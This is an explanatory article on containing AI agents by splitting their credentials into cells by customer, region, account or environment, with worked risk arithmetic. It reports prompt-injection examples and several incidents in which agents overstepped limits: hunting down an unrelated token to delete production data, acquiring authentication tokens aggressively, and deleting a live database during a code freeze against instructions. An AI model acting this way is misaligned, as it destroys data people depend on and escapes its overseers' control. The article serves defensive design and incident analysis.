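# Dividing an AI agent's access by customer, region or account

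## What does it mean to divide an AI agent's reach into cells?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a function that looks up an order or issues a refund. To act on a company's systems, the agent needs credentials, such as passwords, keys or access tokens, which show that its requests are authorized. Dividing the agent's reach means running several separate copies of it, each with credentials, data and a running environment that cover only one part of the business, such as one region or one group of customers. Engineers call such a self-contained part a cell. If a copy makes a mistake or an outsider takes control of it, the harm should stay inside its cell.

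A software company with 1,000 business customers might use an agent to answer their support requests. The agent reads tickets, looks up customer records, changes settings and issues refunds. In the simplest arrangement, it holds one credential that works for all 1,000 customers. The company could instead run the agent as 20 instances, which are separate running copies, each with its own session and a credential that works for only 50 customers. The model, instructions and tools are the same in both arrangements, and so is the work, as long as each ticket concerns a single customer. But one bad action or hijacked session can reach every customer under the shared credential, and at most 50 under the divided ones.

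An agent's reach is everything an instance can read or change through its credentials, network routes and tools. The blast radius is the part of a system that one failure or compromise affects, and it can be no larger than the reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, uses a similar pair of terms, but defines blast radius as the harm that remains possible after all security controls are applied. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive records. A narrower credential takes effect earlier, by limiting which records the agent can read. If the credential covers 50 of 1,000 customers, the instance cannot read the records of the other 950.

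A company can draw the boundaries of its cells by tenant, region or account. A tenant is one of several customers or business units that share a system, like the customers in the example. A region is a geographic area where a cloud provider runs a separate group of data centres. An account is a cloud provider's administrative container for resources and the permissions on them; Google Cloud calls it a project. One cell may hold a single tenant or, as in the example, several dozen.

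### Why an agent may misuse valid access

Much of computer security aims to keep credentials away from people who should not have them. Agents add a further problem, because the rightful holder of a valid credential may do the damage. OpenAI points out that a credential can let an agent into a system without authorising everything the agent might do there. An agent can do harm by mistake, but an outsider can also deliberately make it do harm, and two older ideas from computer security explain how.

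Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows an outsider's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. SQL injection is an older attack in which outsiders slip commands into the text that a website passes to its database. Programmers can prevent it because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, since it receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. For that reason, David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Training and filtering make an injection less likely to succeed, but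 some risk remains. David C therefore advises designing the system so that a successful injection can do little, and not using a language model where the remaining risk is still too high.

A confused deputy is a program with broad authority that is induced to use that authority for someone who lacks it. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy's short 1988 account of a mishap at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare had given a compiler, a program that translates code, permission to write to the compiler's home directory so that it could save usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing file. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for some optional output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the system let it overwrite the billing records. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler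 held authority from both the company and the user and had no way to indicate which one a given request relied on.

The support agent with one credential for 1,000 customers is in the compiler's position. A ticket from one customer may contain text that leads the agent to open another customer's records, and the system that stores the records will allow it because the credential is valid. Hardy could repair the compiler by tying each permission to the file it was for. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the designer has to reduce what the deputy can do while confused. The post repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's privileges. Taken strictly, this would mean a separate credential for each of the 1,000 customers. Cells of 50 are a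 compromise, since a malicious ticket can still lead the agent into the records of 49 other customers.

### Where the idea comes from

Shipbuilders divide a hull with watertight walls called bulkheads, so that a hole floods only one compartment and the ship stays afloat. Michael Nygard (2007) applied the same principle to computer systems in *Release It!*, a book on keeping software running in production. The passage, in O'Reilly's *Pattern5.3 Bulkheads*, describes this as damage containment, in which a team partitions a system so that a failure in one part cannot destroy the whole.

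Large web services divided themselves up so that they could grow. High Scalability's *Cell Architectures* describes several of them. Flickr kept all of a user's data on one cluster of services, and Facebook built its Messages service out of cells, each with its own application servers and data store. Salesforce, which sells business software, ran "pods" of 50 machines, and each pod served many thousands of customers. These companies could grow by adding cells, and a cell's failure affected only the users on it.

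Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published guidance on the practice. AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024), first published in September 2023, says that the company's own teams had built services this way for more than a decade. AWS has kept revising the broader framework that includes this guidance, and its *Document revisions* (2025) lists a large refresh of the reliability part in November 2024.

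AWS defines a cell as an isolated instance of a complete workload that runs independently, shares no state with other cells and handles a subset of the requests. State means any data the system stores, such as the contents of a database. If an application consists of a load balancer, servers and a database, a second cell is a second deployment of all three. If requests are spread evenly across ten cells, a failure in one cell leaves 90% of requests unaffected. Cells do not necessarily require more machines. An application that runs on 30 hosts can divide those same hosts into cells.

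Three further parts make the arrangement work, and each has a counterpart in the support example.

- The partition key is the attribute that decides which cell a request belongs to. For the support agent it would be the customer number on the ticket.
- The cell router is the shared layer that reads the key and passes the request to the right cell. AWS wants it to be as thin as possible and to do nothing else, because every request depends on it and the company cannot divide it up in the same way as the cells.
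- The control plane is the set of shared systems that create, configure and authorise the cells. When the support company signs up more customers than its 20 cells can hold, the control plane sets up cell 21 and gives the router the new addresses.

The choice of key matters most. AWS says the key should follow the "grain of the service", meaning the way the work already divides into pieces that have little to do with one another. Support tickets divide naturally by customer, since a ticket from one business rarely requires the records of another. If the company instead divided tickets by subject, with billing questions in one cell and technical faults in another, every instance would need access to all 1,000 customers, because any customer may ask about either subject. The division would then protect none of them. Some work will involve more than one cell whichever key is chosen. AWS accepts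 this but wants it to be a small share of the total, because dependencies between cells can quickly cancel the benefit of having them.

### What changes when the cell holds an agent

The cells in AWS's guidance are meant to contain overload, software bugs, bad deployments and poison pills, which are malformed requests that break any server that tries to process them. A component that fails in one of these ways stops working or works badly within its own cell, but it does not look for a way into another.

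An agent that fails may carry on working. OpenAI gives the example of an employee, conventional software and an agent each processing invoices and coming across a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse. The employee recognises that renewing it would be a new commitment and asks a manager. The software stops because its rules do not cover the case. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would help it finish the invoices and try to pay for it, and the vendor and the amount may both fall within its limits. Nobody attacked the agent, and no component malfunctioned.

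Agents also look for credentials that nobody meant them to use. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted live customer data belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Notebookcheck, citing the company's founder, Jer Crane, reported that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without asking, it searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion also removed the backups, according to Ticong (2026) in *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*. PocketOS had created the credential only to manage web addresses. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes Crane as saying that the company had no idea the credential also worked for everything else its hosting provider offered, including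 deletion.

PocketOS had a boundary between its staging and production environments, but the agent could reach both because a file it could read contained a credential that worked in both. An agent's reach therefore depends on what an instance is able to use, regardless of its assigned task. The agent in this case ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic, which makes the model, had seen related behaviour during internal pilot use, and its risk report, as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, mentions "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". SecurityWeek reported that in a security exercise in January 2026, an early version of the same model got into an outside organisation's system, which it took to be part of the exercise, and collected further credentials there. These accounts show that agents do this, but not how often,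 and they all concern one model, which Anthropic has since followed with newer ones.

A company that divides an agent therefore has to divide its permissions as well as its servers. Suppose the support company runs its 20 instances on separate servers but gives them all the old credential for 1,000 customers. If one server crashes, only 50 customers wait for an answer, which is all the original pattern promises. But if a malicious ticket takes over one instance, that instance can still open the records of all 1,000. Tumblr's cells, as High Scalability describes them, had the same limitation, because each served its own group of users but stored a copy of every post on the site. That design is reasonable for blog posts, most of which are public, but poor for customer records.

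Following AWS's guidance does divide permissions to some extent, because AWS encourages companies to place cells in separate accounts, and an account is a boundary for permissions as well as for machines. This separation is an extra precaution in a system without agents, but a system with agents depends on it, or something equivalent, for its protection.

### How cells differ from least privilege and rate caps

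A cell limits whose systems an agent's actions can reach. Two other restrictions are easy to confuse with it. Least privilege limits which actions the agent may take, so the support agent may issue refunds but not delete accounts. A rate cap limits how many actions it may take, such as 30 refunds an hour.

None of these can replace the others. An agent that may only issue refunds can still issue them to all 1,000 customers. An agent capped at 30 refunds an hour can pick any 30 customers, and almost any cap allows a single deletion. An instance inside a cell can still do everything its permissions allow to the 50 customers it serves.

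Of the three, least privilege has the most official backing. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers, in its governance framework for agents, to use the principle to limit the tools available to each agent. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has told companies not to let agents run with administrator privileges. In its strictest form, the principle limits which customers an agent can reach as well as which actions it can take, since an agent answering one customer's ticket doesn't need access to the other 999. Permissions would then have to change with every ticket. A cell is a coarser version of the same restriction, whose boundary stays fixed from one task to the next.

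## How much harm does dividing the reach prevent?

With 20 equal cells, a failure that stays inside its cell can harm at most 50 of the support company's 1,000 customers. The effect on average harm is less obvious because the frequency of failures also matters, and running more instances can lead to more failures. The calculations below use made-up failure rates, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and assume that every failure affects every customer within the instance's reach.

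### Failures that come with the tasks

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 tickets a month, and each ticket has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, either because it contains malicious text or because the agent makes a mistake. The company can expect 0.1 failures a month, or about one every ten months. The number of cells doesn't change that rate, because customers send the same tickets either way.

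The expected number of customers harmed each month is 100 with one instance (0.1 × 1,000) and 5 with 20 instances (0.1 × 50). The average and worst-case harm both fall by a factor of 20.

This is the strongest reason to divide an agent, since the failures that set agents apart from other software mostly arise from the tasks they do. Prompt injection comes in the text an agent reads, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's data went wrong in the middle of a routine job. Spreading the same work over more copies makes neither problem more common.

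### Failures that come with the instances

Other failures become more common, because every instance has a credential that may leak and a server that someone may misconfigure. Suppose each instance has a 1% chance of failing each month, independently of the others. A single instance serving 1,000 customers harms an expected 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 customers a month. Twenty instances serving 50 customers each harm an expected 20 × 0.01 × 50, which is also 10. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* gives the general rule that a system with n cells has n times as many failures, each with 1/n of the impact.

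The average harm is the same, but dividing the reach spreads it over more months. With one instance, 99 months in 100 pass without harm, and in the other month everyone is harmed. With 20 instances, the chance of at least one failure in a month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Most of those months involve a single cell. Exactly two cells fail in about 1.6% of all months, and three or more fail in about 0.1%. The chance that all 20 fail in the same month is 1 in 10⁴⁰.

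Frequent small losses are better than a rare total loss if losing everything is far more than 20 times as bad as losing one cell. Suppose the company could recover from harming 50 or 100 customers but would go out of business if it harmed half its customers in one month. With a single instance, the chance of going out of business is 1% a month, or about 70% over ten years. With 20 independent cells, at least ten would have to fail in the same month, and the chance of that is far below one in a trillion.

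Cells also help if the first incident allows the company to prevent the rest. Over a year, a single instance has about an 11% chance of failing, so the expected number of customers harmed is about 114. With 20 instances, there is about a 91% chance that at least one fails. If the company notices the first failure and fixes the weakness everywhere before a second cell fails, the harm stops at 50 customers, and the expected number falls to about 46. The company loses this benefit if the first failure goes unnoticed, as when a cell leaks records for a year without anyone detecting it.

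There is also a case for preferring rare, large losses to frequent, small ones. In *Copysets*, Cidon, Rumble and colleagues (2013) studied data centres that keep three copies of each piece of data on different machines. A power cut can destroy data if all three machines holding a piece fail to restart. Many operators preferred rare, large losses because finding and restoring even one missing piece takes a lot of work. In one calculation for a cluster of 5,000 machines with one power cut a year, the usual way of placing copies would lose about 344 megabytes at every power cut, while the method proposed in *Copysets* would lose 64 gigabytes once every 625 years on average.

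A support company has fixed costs of this kind too, since it must investigate a leak whether 50 customers or 1,000 are affected. Suppose dealing with each incident costs as much as harm to 100 customers, on top of the harm itself. For failures that come with the instances, the expected monthly cost is 0.01 × 1,100 = 11 with one instance and 0.2 × 150 = 30 with 20. Division raises the average cost, so the company would have to justify it by the need to avoid a single incident that harms all 1,000 customers. For failures that come with the tasks, division still lowers the expected cost, from 110 to 15, because the number of incidents does not change.

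AWS argues that dividing a system also improves the average outcome, because small cells fail less often and recover faster. Each cell has a maximum size, so engineers can test it at full load, and they have fewer machines to examine when something breaks. This argument holds for overload and software faults, but it hardly applies to an agent reading a malicious ticket, because a smaller cell doesn't make the model less likely to follow the ticket's instructions.

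Real systems have both kinds of failure at once. *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation* (Taipale and Lainio, 2026) models services grouped into domains, each with a master key that issues credentials for its services. If every master key is equally likely to be stolen, the expected harm from stolen keys is the same however many domains there are, as with the instances above. But services can also pass credentials to one another, so an outsider who takes over one service may gain several more. Adding domains reduces this harm because the number of services stays the same, while each compromised service can expose fewer others in its smaller domain.

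Taipale and Lainio tested this on a map of calls among 32 services, assuming no risk to the master keys and allowing up to six domains. The best divisions cut expected harm by 31% to 36%, depending on how much delay the system could tolerate. Boundaries chosen only to minimise delay cut it by about 12%. The risk figures were synthetic, so the percentages are not forecasts, but the gap suggests that the position of the boundaries matters as well as their number.

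### Causes that strike every cell

So far each failure has affected one cell. A common-cause failure is a single fault that affects several cells at once because they share something, such as a model or a faulty update. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance each month of a fault that harms all 1,000 customers. This adds 0.002 × 1,000 = 2 to the expected number of customers harmed per month, and adding more cells does not lower that figure. The last three columns of this table give the expected number of customers harmed per month by each source of failure.

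| Cells | Most customers one confined failure can harm | From tasks | From instances | From the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 2 |

For the undivided agent, the common cause adds little to the 100 customers harmed through tasks. With one cell per customer, it causes 20 times as much harm as the tasks do. It also keeps the chance of losing everyone from falling below 0.2% a month, or about 21% over ten years, however many cells there are. Past a certain point, more cells therefore add to the running costs but remove very little risk.

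*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a paper by two Federal Reserve economists, proves a general version of this result. It measures risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of months. In the model, each agent's harm has two parts, one specific to that agent and one caused by a shock that hits every agent. As the number of agents grows, the specific parts average out, but the shared part remains in full.

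At the rates used here for instances and the common cause, a very large divided fleet would harm 21% of customers on average in the worst 1% of months. Without the common cause, it would harm 1%. A single undivided instance would harm 100%, so dividing the agent is still a large improvement.

The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, faces the same problem with backup equipment, since two pumps are little better than one if the same fault disables both. Its risk handbook describes a simple model in which a fraction β of a component's failures affect the whole group and the rest affect that component alone. At the support company, an instance has about a 1.2% chance of failing in a month, and the common cause accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that, so β is about one sixth. A company needs at least a rough estimate of β to know how much harm its cells prevent.

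The NRC lists shared design, maintenance and operating practices among the things that make components fail together. Physical and organisational separation seems to help. In a preliminary review of 341 common-cause events, only about 10% involved similar components in different reactor units. The support company's instances have much more in common than two reactors do, because they run the same model with the same instructions and may all receive an update on the same afternoon.

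Copies of an agent share bugs, as copies of any software do, but they also share judgement. A sentence in a ticket that persuades one instance to ignore its instructions will probably persuade the others. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured the extent to which copies of a model make the same mistakes. Ten agents running one small model answered questions with two possible answers, and the correlation between their errors was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. N agents with correlation ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents. For these ten, that was about 1.4, and it stayed close to that when the number of agents rose to 40.

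The agents in the experiment all answered the same questions, but cells normally receive different tickets, and a mistake about one customer's invoice does not cause mistakes in the other 19 cells. The result therefore does not mean that 20 cells limit harm only as much as 1.4 would. The correlation matters when the same input reaches many cells, which an attacker can arrange by sending the same message to every customer's support queue.

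Nagaraj and Lee make a similar point about agents that can infect one another. Suppose each compromised agent in a large fleet would, on average, compromise two more. An outbreak that takes hold then reaches about 80% of the agents. If the company splits the fleet into 20 isolated groups, an outbreak that starts in one group reaches about 4% of the fleet. But this limit applies to each starting point, so an attacker who starts an outbreak in every group still reaches about 80%.

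Using several models may solve only part of the problem. When Begin and colleagues compared different small models, the correlation fell to 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Mixing more capable models may help less. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of agents in simulated financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies made more similar errors than two weaker models from one company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how independent a group of models is. A company that mixes models to protect its cells should therefore test whether the same inputs defeat all of them.

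Releasing changes gradually is a more dependable way to limit harm from faults a company introduces itself. AWS advises updating one cell or a few cells at a time and reversing the change at the first sign of trouble. Suppose half of the 0.2% risk comes from bad updates. If the support company tries each update on one cell and always catches the fault there, a bad update harms 50 customers instead of 1,000. The expected harm from common causes falls from 2 customers a month to 1.05, and the chance that all 1,000 are harmed falls to 0.1%. Even a long trial won't reveal a weakness that does no harm until an attacker finds it.

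Insurers have the same problem on a larger scale, with client companies in place of cells. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, as saying that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million caused by one company's agent, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further upstream. The insurer Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many clients at the same time. Dividing an agent helps a company with the losses that insurers are more willing to cover, but still leaves it exposed to many of the widespread failures that they are reluctant to insure.

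### Cells of unequal size

Twenty cells give much less protection if one of them is very large. Suppose one cell holds 500 of 1,000 customers and the other 19 share the rest. The worst failure confined to one cell then harms half the customers. The average harm per incident also rises. If tickets arrive in proportion to customers, half the incidents occur in the large cell, and each one harms half the customers.

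In general, a cell with a share s of the customers has a share s of the incidents, and each of those incidents harms a share s of the customers. The cell therefore adds s² to the expected share of customers harmed per incident, and the total is the sum of the squared shares. For 20 equal cells, that is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. If one cell holds half the customers and the other 19 split the rest equally, it is 0.5² + 19 × (0.5/19)², or about 0.26. The 20 unequal cells then give about the same average protection as four equal ones. At 0.1 incidents a month, the company can expect to harm 26 customers a month instead of 5.

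The formula also shows which cell to split. Splitting the large cell in half reduces the expected share from 0.26 to about 0.14. Splitting each of the 19 small cells instead would create many more cells and reduce it by less than 0.01. For failures that come with the instances, however, every cell fails equally often, so the expected harm remains 10 customers a month regardless of cell sizes, although the worst case is still 500.

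Counting affected customers can also give a misleading measure of harm, because one customer may account for much of the company's revenue or data. AWS suggests giving such a customer one or more dedicated cells. A dedicated cell keeps a failure caused by a small customer's ticket from reaching the large customer, and vice versa, but it doesn't reduce the harm when the large customer's own cell fails.

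### Why shuffle sharding does not contain a hijacked agent

AWS also uses shuffle-sharding, which appears to give far better isolation than ordinary sharding with the same number of machines. *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding*, by AWS engineer Colm MacCárthaigh, explains it with eight workers, which could be servers or any other component that does the work. In ordinary sharding, the company splits the workers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to a pair. If one customer's requests crash both workers in a pair, everyone assigned to that pair is cut off, a quarter of all customers.

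In shuffle sharding, the pairs may overlap. One customer might have workers 1 and 4, and another workers 1 and 8. Eight workers taken two at a time give 28 possible pairs. If the company spreads its customers evenly over them, a customer who crashes both of its workers completely cuts off only the 1 in 28 customers on exactly the same pair. A customer who shares just one of those workers can still get service from the other. (An earlier post, AWS's *Shuffle Sharding*, gives the number of pairs as 56, which counts each pair twice.)

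AWS developed the method for Route 53, its service for looking up internet domain names, to cope with attackers who flood a domain with traffic. Route 53 has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each domain, which allows about 730 billion combinations. No two customers' domains share more than two servers, so a flood aimed at one domain leaves every other customer's domains with at least two working servers.

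The benefit depends on retrying. If one worker doesn't answer a request, the request goes to another, and the customer barely notices. But retrying cannot undo the harm once a hijacked worker has read records, which it can do without crashing.

For an agent, the overlap exposes more customers. If each of the eight workers served a separate group of customers, one hijacked worker could reach an eighth of all customers. Under shuffle sharding, two workers must have access to each customer's data, so each worker can reach a quarter. A malicious customer may also hijack both workers assigned to it, perhaps because a retry passes the same ticket from one to the other. Of the 28 possible pairs, 13 include at least one of them, so together they can reach about 46% of customers. With four fixed pairs, the same attack reaches 25%.

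AWS allows shuffle sharding inside a cell but not across cells, because cells must not share state. The support company could therefore let several workers share the load within one cell of 50 customers, and a hijacked worker could reach at most those 50.

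## Should the boundaries follow customers, regions, accounts or environments?

The calculations so far are for dividing the support company's agent by customer. A company can also divide access by region, by cloud account or by environment, separating the live system (production) from staging. An agent that reads messages from outsiders mainly needs boundaries between customers, while one that builds or repairs systems mainly needs a boundary between staging and production. Regional boundaries matter most when the law restricts where data may go. Separate accounts can be used to enforce any of these divisions. Most companies will need to combine at least two.

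### Lines between customers

Dividing access by customer suits work that arrives as a request from one customer, such as support, billing or insurance claims. The person who writes a ticket normally belongs to a single customer. If instructions in the ticket hijack an agent instance that can reach only that customer's data, the writer gains access to nothing outside their own company. The boundary also limits honest mistakes, because an instance that can open only one customer's records cannot send that customer the invoices of another business with a similar name.

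A customer boundary does not separate people who work for the same customer. An agent handling a junior employee's ticket may still reach a director's salary record, because both people's data are in the same cell. The boundary also doesn't help with work that has no particular customer, such as releasing a new version of the software.

It also offers little protection if an attacker gets into the systems underneath. Railway, a hosting company, keeps its customers' projects in separate workspaces, but they all depend on the same host. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an intruder moved across several of Railway's own systems. The intruder decrypted customers' configuration variables, where companies often keep passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours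 after the first exploit on 20 October 2026.

### Lines between regions

Regional boundaries suit systems that a company deploys separately in each region. An agent repairing the Frankfurt copy of a service seldom needs to change the one in Mumbai, so restricting its access to Frankfurt can confine a mistake to that region's customers. But regions are few and large, so if the support company has four, a hijacked instance can still reach hundreds of customers. Separate data centres also don't limit permissions by themselves. On AWS, a role (a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on) works in every region the account uses unless someone restricts it.

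An incident at Amazon shows how hard it can be to tell whether a regional boundary limited the damage. In December 2025, an internal change interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on cloud services. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, an article in The Decoder, summarises the account of the newspaper's sources, who said Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and nobody else had to approve the change.

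Amazon disputes this account. In a published reply, it attributes the interruption to a misconfigured role and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It says the event affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told Reuters that the region was one of two in mainland China. Amazon calls the interruption brief but has not said how long it lasted.

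The two sides disagree more about blame than about events. Amazon doesn't dispute that AI tools were involved, but called it a coincidence. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also quotes Amazon as saying the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". An agent that inherits an engineer's role also inherits any mistake in that role, so both explanations can be true. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production.

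Amazon has not said publicly whether the role worked only in the affected region. If it did, the limit would have prevented Kiro from deleting anything elsewhere. If the role worked in all 39 regions, the other 38 were unaffected because Kiro did not act on them. Cost Explorer may also run as a separate copy in each region, in which case the other copies would have kept running however many regions the role covered. AWS makes its customers use separate accounts and credentials for mainland China, but it is not known whether its own engineers' roles are divided the same way. The case is evidence that the harm stayed in one region, but only weak evidence that a regional limit on the agent's permissions kept it there.

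A different set of outages suggests that Amazon's internal limits do not always hold. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that Amazon held a meeting in March 2026 after several failures of its shopping site and app. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI and that AI was not the cause. It explained that its systems had let an engineering team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

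### When the law requires a regional line

Sometimes the law settles the question before a company estimates any harm, because data residency rules restrict where companies may keep certain data. China requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle personal data above a set volume, to store that data in China. The Reserve Bank of India requires payment companies to store their transaction records in India. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't require storage in Europe, but it allows a company to transfer personal data to other countries only under certain conditions, such as a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately or a contract on approved terms.

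Where an agent runs matters as well as where the database is. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, says that remote access from outside the European Economic Area counts as a transfer, and gives support work as an example. If a support company runs its agent in Virginia and the agent reads a ticket stored in Frankfurt, the company may have transferred the data even though the database never moved.

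A regional cell for an agent has to include everything that receives the text of a record. The model service receives it with each request, and the session history and logs may keep it for months. Some cloud providers send model requests to whichever region has spare capacity, so a company with data residency requirements has to turn that feature off or limit it to permitted regions.

Legal regions may also differ from the provider's regions. A customer based in Paris may have employees in India whose payment records have to stay there. The company then has to assign each record to a region by the law that applies to it, rather than by the address of the customer's head office.

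### Lines between accounts

An account can hold one customer, one region, one environment or the whole business, so a company that uses accounts as boundaries still has to decide what goes in each one. Accounts make strong boundaries because a credential from one has no rights in another unless someone grants them. A company can lose that separation by giving agents in several accounts the same role.

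In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a live system that a separate account might have protected. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a new website to AWS and wanted it to share infrastructure with DataTalks.Club, an established course site. Claude advised against sharing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, but Grigorev went ahead. Nolan reports that, because of a set-up mistake on a new laptop, the automation then misidentified which resources were real. A clean-up meant to remove duplicates erased the live system.

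Grigorev says in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the deletion erased two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automated snapshots meant to protect them. AWS support helped restore the database in about 24 hours. If the new site had been in its own account, and the agent had held credentials only for that account, the same mistake could not have reached the course records. The model had given sensible advice about sharing, but that did not limit what the agent could delete an hour later.

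An entire account can also fail, because the provider controls it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund. The fund had copies in more than one region, but the deletion removed them all, and only a backup with another company saved the data. In May 2026, Google blocked the hosting company Railway's account, which took Railway offline. Dividing agents' access more finely inside those accounts would not have prevented either failure.

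### Lines between environments

A boundary between staging and production suits agents that write code, change databases or manage servers. These agents learn by trying things, and a failed attempt in staging should do no harm. The boundary doesn't limit how many customers an agent can reach in production, so an agent that works in both environments needs a second boundary within production.

Several agents have crossed from testing into production, or changed production when they had been told to leave it alone. Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. A year later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to the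 Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). These cases show that the mistake has persisted through several generations of models, but not how often agents make it, because such cases reach the press when they end badly.

The PocketOS deletion is the best documented case, because both the customer and the host published accounts of it. It happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Some reports say Friday 25 April, but the 25th was a Saturday. The founder, Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X that Saturday. The post places the deletion on the previous afternoon and calls 23 April the day before the incident.

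The events ran as follows.

1. The agent, the coding tool Cursor, met the mismatched credential in staging and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's host. It used the web-address token that it had found in an unrelated file.
2. Railway's programming interface accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. The backups disappeared from view with it, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.
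3. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later the host still could not say whether it could recover the data. PocketOS went back to a backup that was three months old.
4. On Saturday morning, car rental firms had customers arriving to collect vehicles and no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.
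5. On Sunday, Railway recovered the data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour, but the guess would have been harmless if the token had worked only in staging.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a token with narrower access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account, and Abdelwahab accepts that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

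A narrower token might not have been enough. The tokens on Abdelwahab's list are mostly limited by where they work, and the list includes finer permissions only for outside apps that act on a user's behalf. Someone who manages live web addresses needs a token that works in production, and that token might still have been able to delete the production volume. It is safer to keep an agent working on staging from accessing any file that contains a production credential, whatever the credential is for.

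### What PocketOS recovered

Reports conflict on whether the data was recovered. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the most recent months. Jarmak's monograph *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (August 2026) uses a Reddit post to describe what appears to be the same deletion, and says that nobody could recover the backups.

Both parties to the incident say otherwise. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data. Crane confirmed the recovery in a post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, which describes the restoration as apparently complete. Leib's (2026) *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of making contact with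 Crane. Leib calls that Sunday the day after the incident, but it was two days after, which matches the two days given in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

The two sides also describe the backups differently. Crane quoted Railway's documentation, which said that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and concluded that the backups were stored in the same place as the original data. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway keeps another set offsite in case it loses a data centre. Neither he nor Cooper says which copy the recovered data came from.

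PocketOS had no good reason to expect Railway to recover its data. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that a deletion made through the API was immediate and permanent. In a later thread, *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, the user shkumbin asked Railway to restore lost data as a one-time exception. Railway replied automatically that it reserves its platform-level tools for catastrophic cases. It has since changed the API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours, and it delays deleting backups too.

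### Backups belong in a cell of their own

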